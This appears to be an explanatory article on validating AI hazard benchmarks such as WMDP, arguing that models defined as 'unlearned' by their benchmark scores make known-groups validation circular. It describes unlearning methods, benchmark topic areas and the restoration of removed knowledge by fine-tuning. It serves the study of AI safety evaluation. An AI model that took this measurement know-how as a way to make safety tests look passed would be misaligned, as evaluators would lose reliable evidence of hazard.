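# Circular group definitions in the validation of AI hazard benchmarks

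## Hazard benchmarks and validation by known groups

A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks meant to measure how much an AI system could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and treat a high score as a warning. The warning is useful only if the score tracks the danger, and validation tests whether it does. Psychologists developed validation methods for tests of people, and researchers have since applied them to tests of AI. In one of these methods, known-groups validation, researchers give the test to groups already known to differ in the property of interest and check whether their scores differ as well.

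### Criteria and constructs

The most direct check on a test compares its scores with the outcome it should predict. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual procedure, called criterion validation. The investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome, called the criterion, for the same people, and computes a correlation. The content of the test hardly matters. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but still use a block test because the score predicts something he does care about.

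Some AI benchmarks could go through this procedure. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, propose it for MedQA, a widely used set of short patient descriptions with multiple-choice diagnoses. Hospitals hold patient charts, so a researcher can match the exam cases with similar real ones and check whether a model's accuracy on the exam predicts its accuracy on the charts. Alaa and colleagues also used clinical data as an outside criterion to examine popular medical benchmarks and found significant gaps in their validity.

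No comparable archive exists for hazard benchmarks. Fortunately, there have been too few of the mass-casualty attacks they are meant to predict to provide one, and nobody can stage such attacks to see which models help. A single attack would also provide little evidence, because a correlation needs outcomes for many models and an investigator would have to separate the model's contribution from the attacker's own skill and materials. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, since intrusions are common and leave traces, but the recorded incidents fall far short of providing an outcome for each tested model. Developers therefore measure something more accessible, such as knowledge of virology or software exploits, as a proxy for the harm.

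Cronbach and Meehl addressed a similar problem in psychological testing. They cite a committee of the American Psychological Association, which noted that the difficulty with clinical tests is often "finding any criterion at all". They use "construct" to mean a postulated attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that investigators assume affects test performance but cannot observe directly. For a hazard benchmark, the construct is hazardous capability. Construct validation tests many predictions instead of comparing scores with a single criterion. If a test measures anxiety, theory predicts that its scores will correlate with some things and not with others, and the test can fail any of these predictions. In an example Cronbach and Meehl invented, the average score falls across four diagnosed groups, from patients with anxiety states, through patients with depression and normal people,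 to psychopathic personalities. A theory of anxiety would predict roughly that order, so the result supports the test, as do several correlations.

### The known-groups method

The comparison of diagnosed groups is a case of known-groups validation. Cronbach and Meehl say that where the theory of a construct implies that one group should score higher than another, an investigator may check directly whether it does. Their example is a scale of attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave checked by comparing church members with people who did not go to church. Churchgoing is an imperfect indicator of the attitude, since some people attend out of habit and some believers stay at home, but if the two groups had scored alike, the result would still have seriously challenged the test. The method is better for detecting a bad test than for confirming a good one, because a difference in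 scores could reflect the intended construct or anything else that sets churchgoers apart from their neighbours.

Cronbach and Meehl also expect only a coarse correspondence between score and group, because members of the two groups should overlap. Too close a match indicates that the test is to some degree invalid. Intelligence testers, for instance, first select items that correspond to children's age, but Cronbach and Meehl would regard an item that correlated .95 with age in an elementary school as suspect, presumably because it measures little besides age.

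*Improving Major Depressive Episode Assessment* reports a successful check of a depression questionnaire, the QuEDS. The study compared the scores of 38 patients in a major depressive episode with those of 265 people from outside the clinic. The patients averaged 28.5 and the others 6.5, with a standard deviation of about 6 points in each group. The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn patient outscores a randomly drawn non-patient, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. Its confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 0.99. The two groups' scores overlapped slightly, and a cut-off score of 19 correctly classified 94% of the patients and 98% of the others.

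Part of this wide gap comes from the choice of groups. People in a depressive episode already differ greatly from the general population, and a questionnaire that separates the two groups may do much worse with the doubtful cases in between, which are the ones a doctor needs help with. The comparison is also informative only to the extent that somebody established who was depressed without using the questionnaire. Usually a psychiatrist makes that judgement, and it can be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Even a routine validation report should therefore describe the psychiatrist's qualifications and amount of contact with the patients, so that readers can judge whether the criterion is any good.

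Groups can also differ in several respects at once. *The translation, validity and reliability of the German version*, a paper on a questionnaire about how people perceive their own backs, compared back-pain patients with healthy controls. The researchers had not matched the groups for age or sex, either of which may affect body perception, so they adjusted the comparison statistically for age, sex and body mass index. Such an adjustment can account only for differences that researchers have recorded.

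Investigators can avoid some of this trouble by changing their subjects instead of selecting ones who already differ. Cronbach and Meehl observe that when it is hard to tell individuals apart by any means other than the test, an experimenter can induce a difference and see whether the test detects it. Porteus, who had devised a test in which people trace their way through mazes, found that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his mazes but showed no impairment on conventional verbal tests. He argued that the maze test was therefore the better measure of planfulness. His argument depends on the drop being selective, because patients who had simply become slow or tired would probably have done worse on both kinds of test.

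### Language-model benchmarks and WMDP

Developers of language-model benchmarks have only partly taken up this programme. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmark articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. In 53.4% of the articles, the developers offered some evidence of construct validity, though even a suggestion that their design better captured what users intend could count. Only 35.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with others on similar phenomena, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The last figure matters for known groups because, without an estimate of error, nobody can tell a small gap between two sets of models from noise. The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers of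 the same article averaged .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Bean and colleagues name face, predictive, content, ecological, convergent and discriminant validity among the aspects their questions covered, but not known-groups comparison, so the 53.4% is not a measure of how many developers tried it.

Among hazard benchmarks, the main published case for known-groups validation is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built it with academics and technical consultants, who wrote four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology topics include dual-use virology and enhanced pathogens, many of the cyber questions follow the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to keeping control of a compromised machine, and the chemistry questions run from obtaining materials to deployment.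 The Center for AI Safety counted 4,157 questions in its launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*. The current version, which Li and colleagues published in peer-reviewed form at the ICML conference, has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, an entry in a UK government library of ready-made evaluations, gives the same total. The letter to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer, and guessing yields 25%. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues included as an upper bound in 2024, scored 82.2% on biology, 55.3% on cybersecurity and 64.7% on chemistry.

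WMDP is an indirect measure of hazard in more than one way. Before release, domain experts flagged questions that they thought contained sensitive information, and Li and colleagues removed them; for biology and chemistry, two further experts checked every question. The published test therefore omits the material that the experts judged most dangerous, and a score on the remaining questions is used as a proxy for knowledge of that material. Expert authorship is a reason to think that the questions cover the right topics, but it does not establish that a model with a high score could help anyone do harm.

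A validation has two claims to support. The first is that the test detects the knowledge its questions cover, and the second is that this knowledge tracks real hazard. A common objection to WMDP concerns the second claim. Someone who wants a biological weapon also needs reagents and equipment, and these may be the true bottleneck. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, and that some knowledge helps people get around it, such as knowledge of weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. They add that knowing about more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even where other obstacles remain. These replies give decent grounds for measuring knowledge, but none of them measures how much the danger rises when a score goes from 40% to 70%. Even if a benchmark fully succeeds in detecting knowledge, the claim about hazard could remain unsettled.

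### Models made to lack the knowledge

A known-groups check on WMDP needs some models that have the hazardous knowledge and others that lack it. Small or old models lack it, but they are also weaker in many other ways, so a gap in scores between a weak model and a strong one could come from reading ability or general knowledge. Ideally, the models compared would differ only in hazardous knowledge.

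Unlearning seems to supply one. The word refers to altering a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Engineers tell the method what to remove by means of a forget set, a collection of texts on the unwanted subject. For biology, Li and colleagues used papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity they searched the code-hosting site GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed technical content on attacking computer systems, and kept passages rated 9 or higher. Their method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), then trains the model further so as to minimise a sum of two terms:

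L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Both terms are computed from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text at one of its internal layers. L_forget is the average squared distance, over the forget set, between the activations and a fixed, scaled-up random vector. Reducing this distance pushes the activations on hazardous text far from their normal values, which makes them hard for later layers to process. L_retain is the average squared distance between the altered model's activations and the original model's on harmless text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. Keeping it small limits how much the training changes the model's processing of other text, and the number α sets the weight of L_retain.

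The resulting scores look much like those of Porteus's patients. After RMU, the accuracy of Yi-34B, an openly available model, fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on WMDP's biology questions and from 49.7% to 29.0% on its cyber questions, not far above chance. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering many academic subjects, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%.

Data filtering aims at the same result as unlearning, but the developer removes chosen texts before training starts, so the model never learns from them. Two models trained the same way, one on the full collection of texts and one on the filtered collection, then form a pair. Filtering takes more compute because it requires training a model from the beginning, while unlearning can start from a finished one.

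Such pairs are attractive as known groups because the two models have the same size and design and roughly equal general ability. Much of the matching that is difficult in studies of patients is therefore already done, and the altered or filtered model can serve as a ready-made low group. Li and colleagues themselves use an unlearned model to argue that WMDP is a reasonable proxy.

Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching suggests some care in interpreting a fall in score after unlearning. A rise in a pupil's test score after coaching is evidence that the test measures intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves the pupil's intellectual work at school, and evidence against it if the coaching improves only test-taking. Unlearning is something like coaching in reverse. A fall in the score may accompany a real loss of knowledge, or the model may only have become worse at answering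 questions of that form.

Thurstone and Chave could distinguish their groups by church attendance, and Porteus could distinguish his by who had undergone an operation. A language model is labeled "unlearned" when an engineer has run a procedure intended to remove hazardous knowledge from it. Someone must still establish that the knowledge is gone before the model can serve as a member of the low group.

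## When the definition of a group is circular

A group definition is circular when the rule for sorting models or people into groups depends on the test that the investigator wants to validate with those groups. For example, the most convenient evidence that an unlearned model has lost its hazardous knowledge is the drop in its benchmark score. An investigator who puts the model in the low group because of that drop, and then cites the same drop to show that the benchmark is valid, has assumed the conclusion.

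### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose engineers apply an unlearning method M to several models, and someone wants to validate a hazard benchmark T. The faulty argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Method M removed hazardous knowledge from the models.
2. The models treated with M score low on T.
3. So T measures hazardous knowledge.

This looks like an ordinary known-groups check. The first premise puts the treated models in the low group, and the second gives their scores. If the engineers had some other evidence for the first premise, such as experts who had questioned the models at length and learned nothing useful, the low scores would be evidence for T. They would not be proof, because M might have damaged some other ability that T also requires.

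Now suppose the engineers' only reason for believing that M removed the knowledge is that the scores on T fell. They are then assuming that a low score on T indicates a lack of hazardous knowledge, which is the conclusion. Anyone who doubted T therefore has no reason to accept the first premise. T may still be an excellent test, but the argument provides no evidence either way. Similarly, if a nurse labels patients as feverish whenever an untested thermometer reads above 38 degrees, she will find that the thermometer separates feverish patients from healthy ones without error, even if its readings are random numbers.

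Each half of the circular argument is reasonable by itself. Engineers who develop unlearning methods need some measure of success, and many of them take the benchmark's validity for granted. Li and colleagues define success as lower accuracy on WMDP with general performance preserved. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) states that "lower accuracy implies more successful forgetting", and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats WMDP accuracy as reflecting whether a model "has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge". These statements use the test to judge a method, so they are only as reliable as the test. The reasoning becomes circular only when someone cites the resulting models as evidence that the test works. That person may be a different author, writing years later, who accepts the label "unlearned" without checking how it was assigned.

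Researchers have a practical reason to rely on the score. The natural standard for an unlearned model is a second model trained on filtered data. Researchers can train one for TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, because a model knows those authors only if it was trained on them. For WMDP, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a true retrained reference as infeasible, because the model under study learned its hazardous knowledge from text across the web. The paper therefore measures forgetting on WMDP only by accuracy on the cyber questions.

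### Three kinds of dependence

A group can depend on a test in more than one way, and some ways do more damage than others.

Score dependence is the plainest form of circularity. Scores on the test decide which models belong to which group, or engineers use those scores to tune the method that produces a group. For example, a laboratory might apply an unlearning method to ten models and find that six fall below 35% on T and four stay above 60%. It might then call the six "unlearned", set the four aside as failures, and report that T separates unlearned models from untreated ones with an AUC of 1. The AUC has to be 1 as long as every untreated model scores above 35%. A quiz on football results could produce the same perfect separation if the laboratory sorted the models by their quiz scores, and the quiz would then look like a valid measure of hazardous knowledge.

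In source dependence, the investigators assign the groups without consulting the scores, but they use the documents or topic list from which the test's questions came. For example, a test author might write 100 questions from 50 virology papers, and an engineer who has never seen a score might use the same papers as the forget set for an unlearning method. If the treated model then does badly on the questions, the result is some evidence for the test, because the method might have had no effect. But the gap in scores would be just as wide if the model had lost only the details in those 50 papers and could still explain the rest of virology. The result therefore supports the claim that the test detects knowledge of the 50 papers, which is much narrower than the claim the author wanted to support.

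WMDP has a connection of this sort, because Li and colleagues put the papers they had used to generate the biology questions into the biology forget set. In the version of their paper with 4,157 questions, the unlearning method was CUT, a forerunner of RMU that used keywords to steer the model's activations, and the biology keywords were the benchmark's own question categories. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, reports that keywords from the answers appeared in the forget set for 92.9% of the biology questions and about 46% of the cyber questions. These figures probably overstate the dependence, since a technical term can appear in a paper that does not contain the fact the question asks for. Still, the difference between the two subjects fits how Li and colleagues collected the texts, since they gathered the cyber passages by searching GitHub rather than from the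 sources of the questions.

Choosing test questions by how well they separate two groups can distort a comparison of those groups, even when the groups are defined independently of the test. Suppose a test author recruits ten virologists and ten literature students and checks their degree certificates. He gives them 300 four-choice questions, keeps the 80 that most virologists answered correctly and most students did not, and reports that the virologists average 85% on the finished test and the students 15%. He was bound to find a gap because he kept only questions that showed one, and some of the 80 will have qualified by luck. The students' average is below the 25% expected from guessing because he threw out many of the questions they happened to guess right.

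Choosing questions in this way is a respectable method of building a test. According to Simply Psychology's *Criterion Validity*, the initial validation of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire for diagnosing mental disorders, involved identifying items that differentiated people with particular psychiatric diagnoses from people without them. But the developers of such a scale cannot also use the gap between those first groups as evidence that the items work, because they chose the items for showing that gap. They need to test the items on new patients and new controls.

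### Raised scores and hidden tuning

The high group can also be defined circularly. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on chosen texts, until its score on T rises from 40% to 75%. She then labels the model highly capable and cites the gap between its score and the original's as evidence that T detects hazardous capability. The extra training may have taught the model virology, but it may also have taught it the style of the questions or the answers themselves.

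Li and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They applied CUT to Mistral-7B, an openly available model, then fine-tuned the model on cybersecurity texts and found that its score on the cyber questions recovered. They concluded that CUT does not stop people from restoring hazardous knowledge to a model whose weights they have. This conclusion assumes that the benchmark is valid. To use the restored model as a known member of the high group, someone would have to show by other means that it had regained the knowledge, for instance by giving it practical hacking tasks that it had failed before the fine-tuning.

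Score dependence is harder to spot when a paper defines its low group by a procedure and mentions no cut-off score. Unlearning methods have settings, such as the layer at which they act, the number of training steps and the weight α on harmless text. An engineer may try fifty combinations, score each altered model on T, and report only the best. Readers then see only the model chosen for its score. Li and colleagues searched over the layer, the number of training batches and values of α from 1 to 10,000, and they reported the results of a search as accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. *KUDA* (2026) reports some results from whichever saved copy of a model performed best during training. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes testing each pairing of layer and intervention strength once, and reports that accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions fell from 43.10%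 to 26.47%. If those tests used the same questions as the final figure, the model was chosen by its score on them.

Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, automated the whole process. A language model writes candidate loss functions, the formulas that unlearning tries to minimise. The system trains a copy of the target model with each candidate L and ranks the candidates by

s(L) = ½ · Utility + ½ · Forget

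where both terms come from an unlearning benchmark's own metrics. The best candidates go back to the language model together with their code, their training history and their full evaluation results, and the language model writes variations for the next round. Batorski and Swoboda want better unlearning methods, and for that purpose the search makes good sense. As a known member of the low group for the same benchmark, however, a model that came out of it would be nearly worthless, because the search had rewarded whatever lowered the score.

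As a precaution, researchers often tune on half of a test's questions and report results on the other half. This removes the advantage of a lucky run, but not the dependence. Suppose T mostly measures familiarity with technical jargon. Tuning on the first half will favour settings that impair the model's grasp of jargon, so its score on the second half will also fall, whether or not the model still knows how to grow a virus.

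### Could the comparison have failed?

Most doubtful cases can be settled by asking whether the investigators could have assigned the groups before anyone took the test, and whether the comparison could then have gone against the test. Thurstone and Chave could identify churchgoers before anyone filled in the attitude scale, and the churchgoers might have scored the same as everybody else. The laboratory that called a model unlearned only if it scored below 35% had ruled out an unfavorable result in advance.

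A fall in scores is not guaranteed, because unlearning methods can fail. When Li and colleagues tried an older method, LLMU, on the model Zephyr-7B, the model's biology accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%. They reasonably took this as a poor result for LLMU. Nobody took it as evidence against WMDP, although a model that had lost its hazardous knowledge and still scored 59.5% would show a serious flaw in the benchmark. No outcome can count against the test if a high score after unlearning always counts against the method and a low score counts in favour of the test.

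Probability theory makes the point exact. Let V be the claim that T detects the knowledge its questions cover, and let D be the observation that the low group scores well below the high group. By Bayes' rule, the odds on V after seeing D are the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(D | V) / P(D | not V). This ratio says how much more probable the gap is if T is valid than if it is not. For someone who starts with a belief of 0.5 in V, the rule simplifies to

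P(V | D) = P(D | V) / (P(D | V) + P(D | not V))

The probabilities in the table are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| How the investigators assigned the groups | Chance of a gap if T is valid | Chance of a gap if T is not valid | Likelihood ratio | Belief in T after a gap | Belief in T after no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By scores on T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | cannot happen |
| By the papers behind T's questions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
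| By training records, without reference to T | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

When the scores define the groups, the gap is certain whether or not T is valid, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief that T is valid stays at 0.5. A 40-point gap is therefore no better evidence of validity than a 10-point gap.

When the groups are based on the source papers, a gap is somewhat more likely if T is valid, but a test that measures little more than recall of those papers would often produce one too, so belief that T is valid rises only to 0.6. The strongest evidence comes from groups assigned without looking at T or its sources, for example by recording which models had virology texts in their training, because T then has a real risk of failing. With these groups, a gap raises belief to about 0.82, and the absence of a gap lowers it to 0.11.

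V covers only the claim about knowledge, and even a ratio of 4.5 leaves the claim about hazard open.

Researchers can ask the same question about their own measures. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) proposes evaluating AI systems that apply written rules by having a second model, the auditor, judge whether each decision is defensible under the rules. The paper's main stated concern is that these measures might record only the auditor's preferences. In one check on this, people judged the decisions without the auditor's involvement. The correlation between their verdicts and the auditor's could have been close to zero, but it was 0.66. In another check, the same auditor used three versions of the same rules. If the measures reflected only its preferences, the results should have been identical, but the share of decisions it classed as ambiguous changed by 10.8 percentage points. The check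 with people is more useful, since an auditor could respond to every change in the rules and still misread them.

### Contamination, leaked questions and development targets

Personnel psychologists have long known of a problem closely related to circular definitions, which they call criterion contamination. It can arise when an employer uses supervisors' ratings as the criterion for whether an aptitude test predicts performance at work. If the supervisors know the test scores, the scores may influence their ratings and create a spurious correlation, according to Simply Psychology. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978 and which form part of the Code of Federal Regulations, require "proper safeguards" to keep test scores out of any judgement of employees that serves as a criterion. The statistical reason for this safeguard does not depend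 on the law, which may change. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent a rule for review in October 2026 that would withdraw the interpretive portions of its version of the Guidelines, probably including the guidance on validating tests.

A supervisor who has seen employees' test scores still watches them work. Her ratings mix what she observed with what the scores led her to expect, so an idle employee with a brilliant score may still get a bad rating. The correlation between scores and ratings will probably be too high, but it could have come out low. In a purely circular definition, the group label contains no observation apart from the score. One way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine that the scores are hidden. The supervisor could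 still rate employees, and her ratings would be a better criterion. An engineer whose only evidence of unlearning was the score could no longer say which of his models were unlearned.

Leaked questions cause a different problem. If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can recall the answers without understanding the subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this in WMDP, many of whose biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Leakage can make individual scores misleading even when the groups are well defined, and developers who keep every question secret can still make the groups misleading by sorting models by score. Groups defined without using the scores can help expose a leak. If developers excluded virology from a model's training but accidentally included the answer sheet, the model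 would score far too well for a member of the low group.

Many engineers use a benchmark as a target. They want a model that does worse on questions about bioweapons, and they adjust their method until it does. Heavy tuning can make the method look better than it is, but it does not weaken the case for the benchmark, because no one is yet using the results to validate it. The argument becomes circular when someone presents these models' low scores as evidence that the benchmark is valid, because the engineers tuned the models to score low on it.

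### Relevance without dependence

This standard might seem to rule out too much. Known groups have to differ in the property the test is meant to measure, so any sensible criterion for defining them will overlap with the test's content. If overlap is a fault, every known-groups comparison has it.

The objection confuses what distinguishes the groups with how we know they differ. Virologists are a suitable high group for a virology test because they know virology, which is as close to the test's content as a criterion can get. The evidence that they know it is their degrees and research records, which they would have even if the test did not exist. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, describes criterion validity as whether scores correlate with "an external criterion of the target construct". The criterion must therefore be both external to the test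 and relevant to the construct. Sorting models by release month would be external to T, but it would reveal nothing about T because the month has no clear connection with hazardous knowledge. The US guidelines likewise require that test scores stay out of the criterion and that the criterion represent important work behaviour or outcomes.

Source dependence is the harder case, because an unlearning method needs texts on the right subject. The method in *SHRED* makes the most informative words of the forget set less probable, so it cannot remove a concept that never appears there. If an engineer avoided all overlap with T, the model would keep the knowledge and would not belong in the low group. The forget set should therefore cover the same subject as the test, but it can use different documents. Li and colleagues partly separated the two by withholding the questions from the unlearning method,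 because they wanted methods that could remove a whole field of knowledge from a limited sample of it. For biology, though, the sample included the papers on which the questions were based. A virologist who had never seen the benchmark could have chosen other papers on the same topics. A fall in scores after unlearning on those papers would have been better evidence that the model had lost more than the contents of its forget set.

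## How much a circular definition inflates a result

When a laboratory sorts models into groups by their scores, the size of the gap between the groups and whether it would reappear on new questions depend on why the scores differed. The easiest case to calculate is when the scores differ only by luck.

### Forty runs that remove nothing

Suppose a laboratory applies an unlearning method to the same model forty times, changing the settings a little each time, and the method does nothing. Every run leaves a model with a true accuracy of 65% on biology questions. The laboratory gives each model 1,273 questions, the number in WMDP's biology section. If each answer has an independent 65% chance of being right, the standard deviation of a model's score is

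√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,273) ≈ 0.0134

or 1.34 percentage points. About two thirds of the models will score between 63.7% and 66.3%.

The laboratory then calls the ten lowest-scoring models "unlearned". Among forty draws from a normal distribution, the lowest ten average 1.24 standard deviations below the true mean and the other thirty average 0.41 above it. The expected gap is therefore 1.65 standard deviations, or 2.2 points. As the number of runs grows, the gap approaches 1.70 standard deviations, or 2.3 points.

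A gap of 2.2 points may sound too small to mislead anyone, but a significance test makes it look decisive. The usual t-value is

t = gap / (s × √(1/10 + 1/30))

where s is the spread of scores within the groups. Sorting creates the gap and also reduces s, from 1.34 points to about 0.93, because it puts similar scores together. The result is a t-value of about 6.5, when a value just above 2 would count as significant at the 5% level. A reader who took the test at face value would put the odds of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in a million, although no model differs from any other.

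Collecting more data does not help. Four times as many questions would halve both the gap and the spread, leaving t unchanged. Using 400 runs instead of 40, and labelling the lowest 100 "unlearned", would raise t above 20.

New questions help because the ten low models were unlucky the first time and have no reason to be unlucky again. On a fresh set of 1,273 questions, the expected gap is zero, though ordinary variation would typically leave a difference of about half a point in either direction. The ten models' average would rise from about 63.3% to 65%, and a careless observer might report that hazardous knowledge had returned. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar mistake, in which researchers divide neurons by their activity before a treatment and find that the initially quiet ones became more active. Neurons that were quiet partly by chance would have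 become more active without any treatment.

Real runs would not meet all the assumptions behind the figure of 1.34 points. The forty models derive from one model, and on most questions a small change to its weights would not change the chosen letter. If only 200 questions could go either way, each with even odds, the standard deviation would be 0.56 points and the expected gap 0.9. The t-value would still be about 6.5. Differences among the runs might also be systematic. A model that had come to favor the letter A would miss many questions because of it, and would miss a similar number on a fresh set.

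Chance variation of this size can distort a choice between settings whose results differ by a point or two. It cannot explain the drop of almost 45 points that Li and colleagues reported in Yi-34B's biology score, which is more than thirty standard deviations. For drops that large, the concern is systematic error.

### A defect that fresh questions share

Now suppose the method leaves the model's knowledge intact but stops it from answering multiple-choice questions on biology. The method takes effect in ten of the forty runs, and those models guess and score 25%. It fails in the other thirty, and those models stay at 65%. To rule out lucky selection, the laboratory writes 1,273 new multiple-choice questions. The ten models score 25% again, and the 40-point gap remains. But if the laboratory asked all forty models to explain the same biology in their own words, the ten would do as well as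 the thirty.

A simple model of the scores separates the two cases. Let the score of run i on question set j be

S_ij = μ + K_i + F_i + E_ij

where μ is the average score, K_i is the run's effect on knowledge, F_i is its effect on the ability to handle questions of this form, and E_ij is luck on that particular set. Fresh questions bring a new E_ij and leave K_i and F_i as they were. If the three effects vary independently and normally among the runs, with variances σ_K², σ_F² and σ_E², then the expected gap on fresh questions is the original gap multiplied by

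(σ_K² + σ_F²) / (σ_K² + σ_F² + σ_E²)

This fraction measures how repeatable the scores are. It treats knowledge and form the same way, and a defect in form can be as repeatable as a loss of knowledge. The table applies the formula to invented cases in which no run removes any knowledge.

| What differs among the forty runs | Gap on the original questions | Gap on fresh questions of the same kind | Gap in knowledge |
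|---|---|---|---|
| Luck only | 2.2 points | 0 | 0 |
| Luck, and a defect that varies with a standard deviation of 3 points | 5.4 points | 4.5 points | 0 |
| Ten runs that can only guess on multiple-choice biology | 40 points | 40 points | 0 |

Held-out questions therefore correct for selection on noise, but they do not protect against a defect that all questions of the same kind share. In the last two rows, a laboratory that wrote fresh questions would be more confident in its mistake than one that did not. To detect the mistake, it would need a check that does not depend on multiple choice.

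### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have measured how often selection on noise gets into published work. A brain scan yields readings from about 100,000 small volumes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers often pick out the voxels that respond in an interesting way before analysing them further. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined this practice in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, and they call it "double dipping" when the same data are used for both the selection and the later analysis. They also count grouping subjects by task performance as selection, and a laboratory does the same with models when it sorts them by score.

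Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 papers that used functional magnetic resonance imaging in five prestigious journals in 2008. They found that 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis whose result was not independent of the selection. Another 20 (14%) described their methods too briefly to judge. These figures measure how often the error occurs and are of little use for estimating how many conclusions were wrong. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that all 57 papers were mistaken in their main claims, since some claims did not rest on the faulty analysis, and they could not measure the distortion in each paper.

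The researchers measured this inflation in two demonstrations. In the first, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions. They divided the data only after this selection, training a program on one half to recognise patterns of brain activity and testing it on the other. The program appeared to identify both the kind of object and the task more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers put random numbers through the same procedure, the program did about as well.

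The first analysis trained and tested on separate halves of the data, but it had already used both halves to select the voxels. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. So one of the two original findings was false and the other was true but exaggerated, and the first analysis gave no way to tell which was which. An engineer makes the same mistake by searching fifty unlearning settings on every WMDP question, then reporting the best setting's score on half of those questions.

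The second demonstration simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. The researchers selected voxels by the difference between A and D, using a strict statistical threshold, and then tested for a difference between A and B. They got a false positive in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a sound test at the 5% level should give about 5. Both the selection and the test used condition A, so noise that raised a voxel's response in A made the voxel more likely to be selected and also inflated the difference between A and B. A laboratory could make a similar error by selecting models on their average score across biology and cybersecurity and then reporting the gap in biology alone.

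Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results" because it makes a paper more attractive to authors, reviewers and editors. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade. His count is not an update of the 42%, because it covers a somewhat different fault. In the studies he describes, researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery because they never test their hypothesis against what the field already knows.

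### Tests that help to define the disease

Medicine has a closer counterpart to the shared defect, called incorporation bias. Researchers judge a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Both require deciding who has the disease, and incorporation bias arises when the test under study is part of that decision. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, cite a study that reported how well a blood protein, troponin T, predicted major cardiac events. The study counted heart attacks among those events and defined a heart attack by raised troponin T.

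In their other, less obvious example, two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure without seeing the result of the blood test the study was evaluating, but they did see the chest X-rays. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. That result mainly shows how much weight the cardiologists gave to an enlarged heart when making the diagnosis.

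*Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (Karch, Koch and colleagues, 2016) estimated the size of the effect for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. Only an autopsy can confirm the diagnosis. For living patients, doctors use a composite of rapidly progressing dementia, at least two of four clinical symptoms and a positive result on at least one of three tests. One of those tests detects a protein called 14-3-3 in the spinal fluid, so a study that measures the protein test's accuracy against the composite is partly comparing the test with itself.

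Karch and colleagues simulated 378 scenarios with the true accuracy fixed in advance. When they judged the protein test against the composite, its measured specificity was up to 20 percentage points too high. Its measured sensitivity ranged from 26 points too low to 24 points too high, and was too high in more than three quarters of the scenarios. In the scenario they considered most realistic, both were about 5 points too high. Doubling the number of simulated patients from 5,000 to 10,000 left the bias almost unchanged. Similarly, a longer test or more runs would not have corrected the result for the laboratory with forty models.

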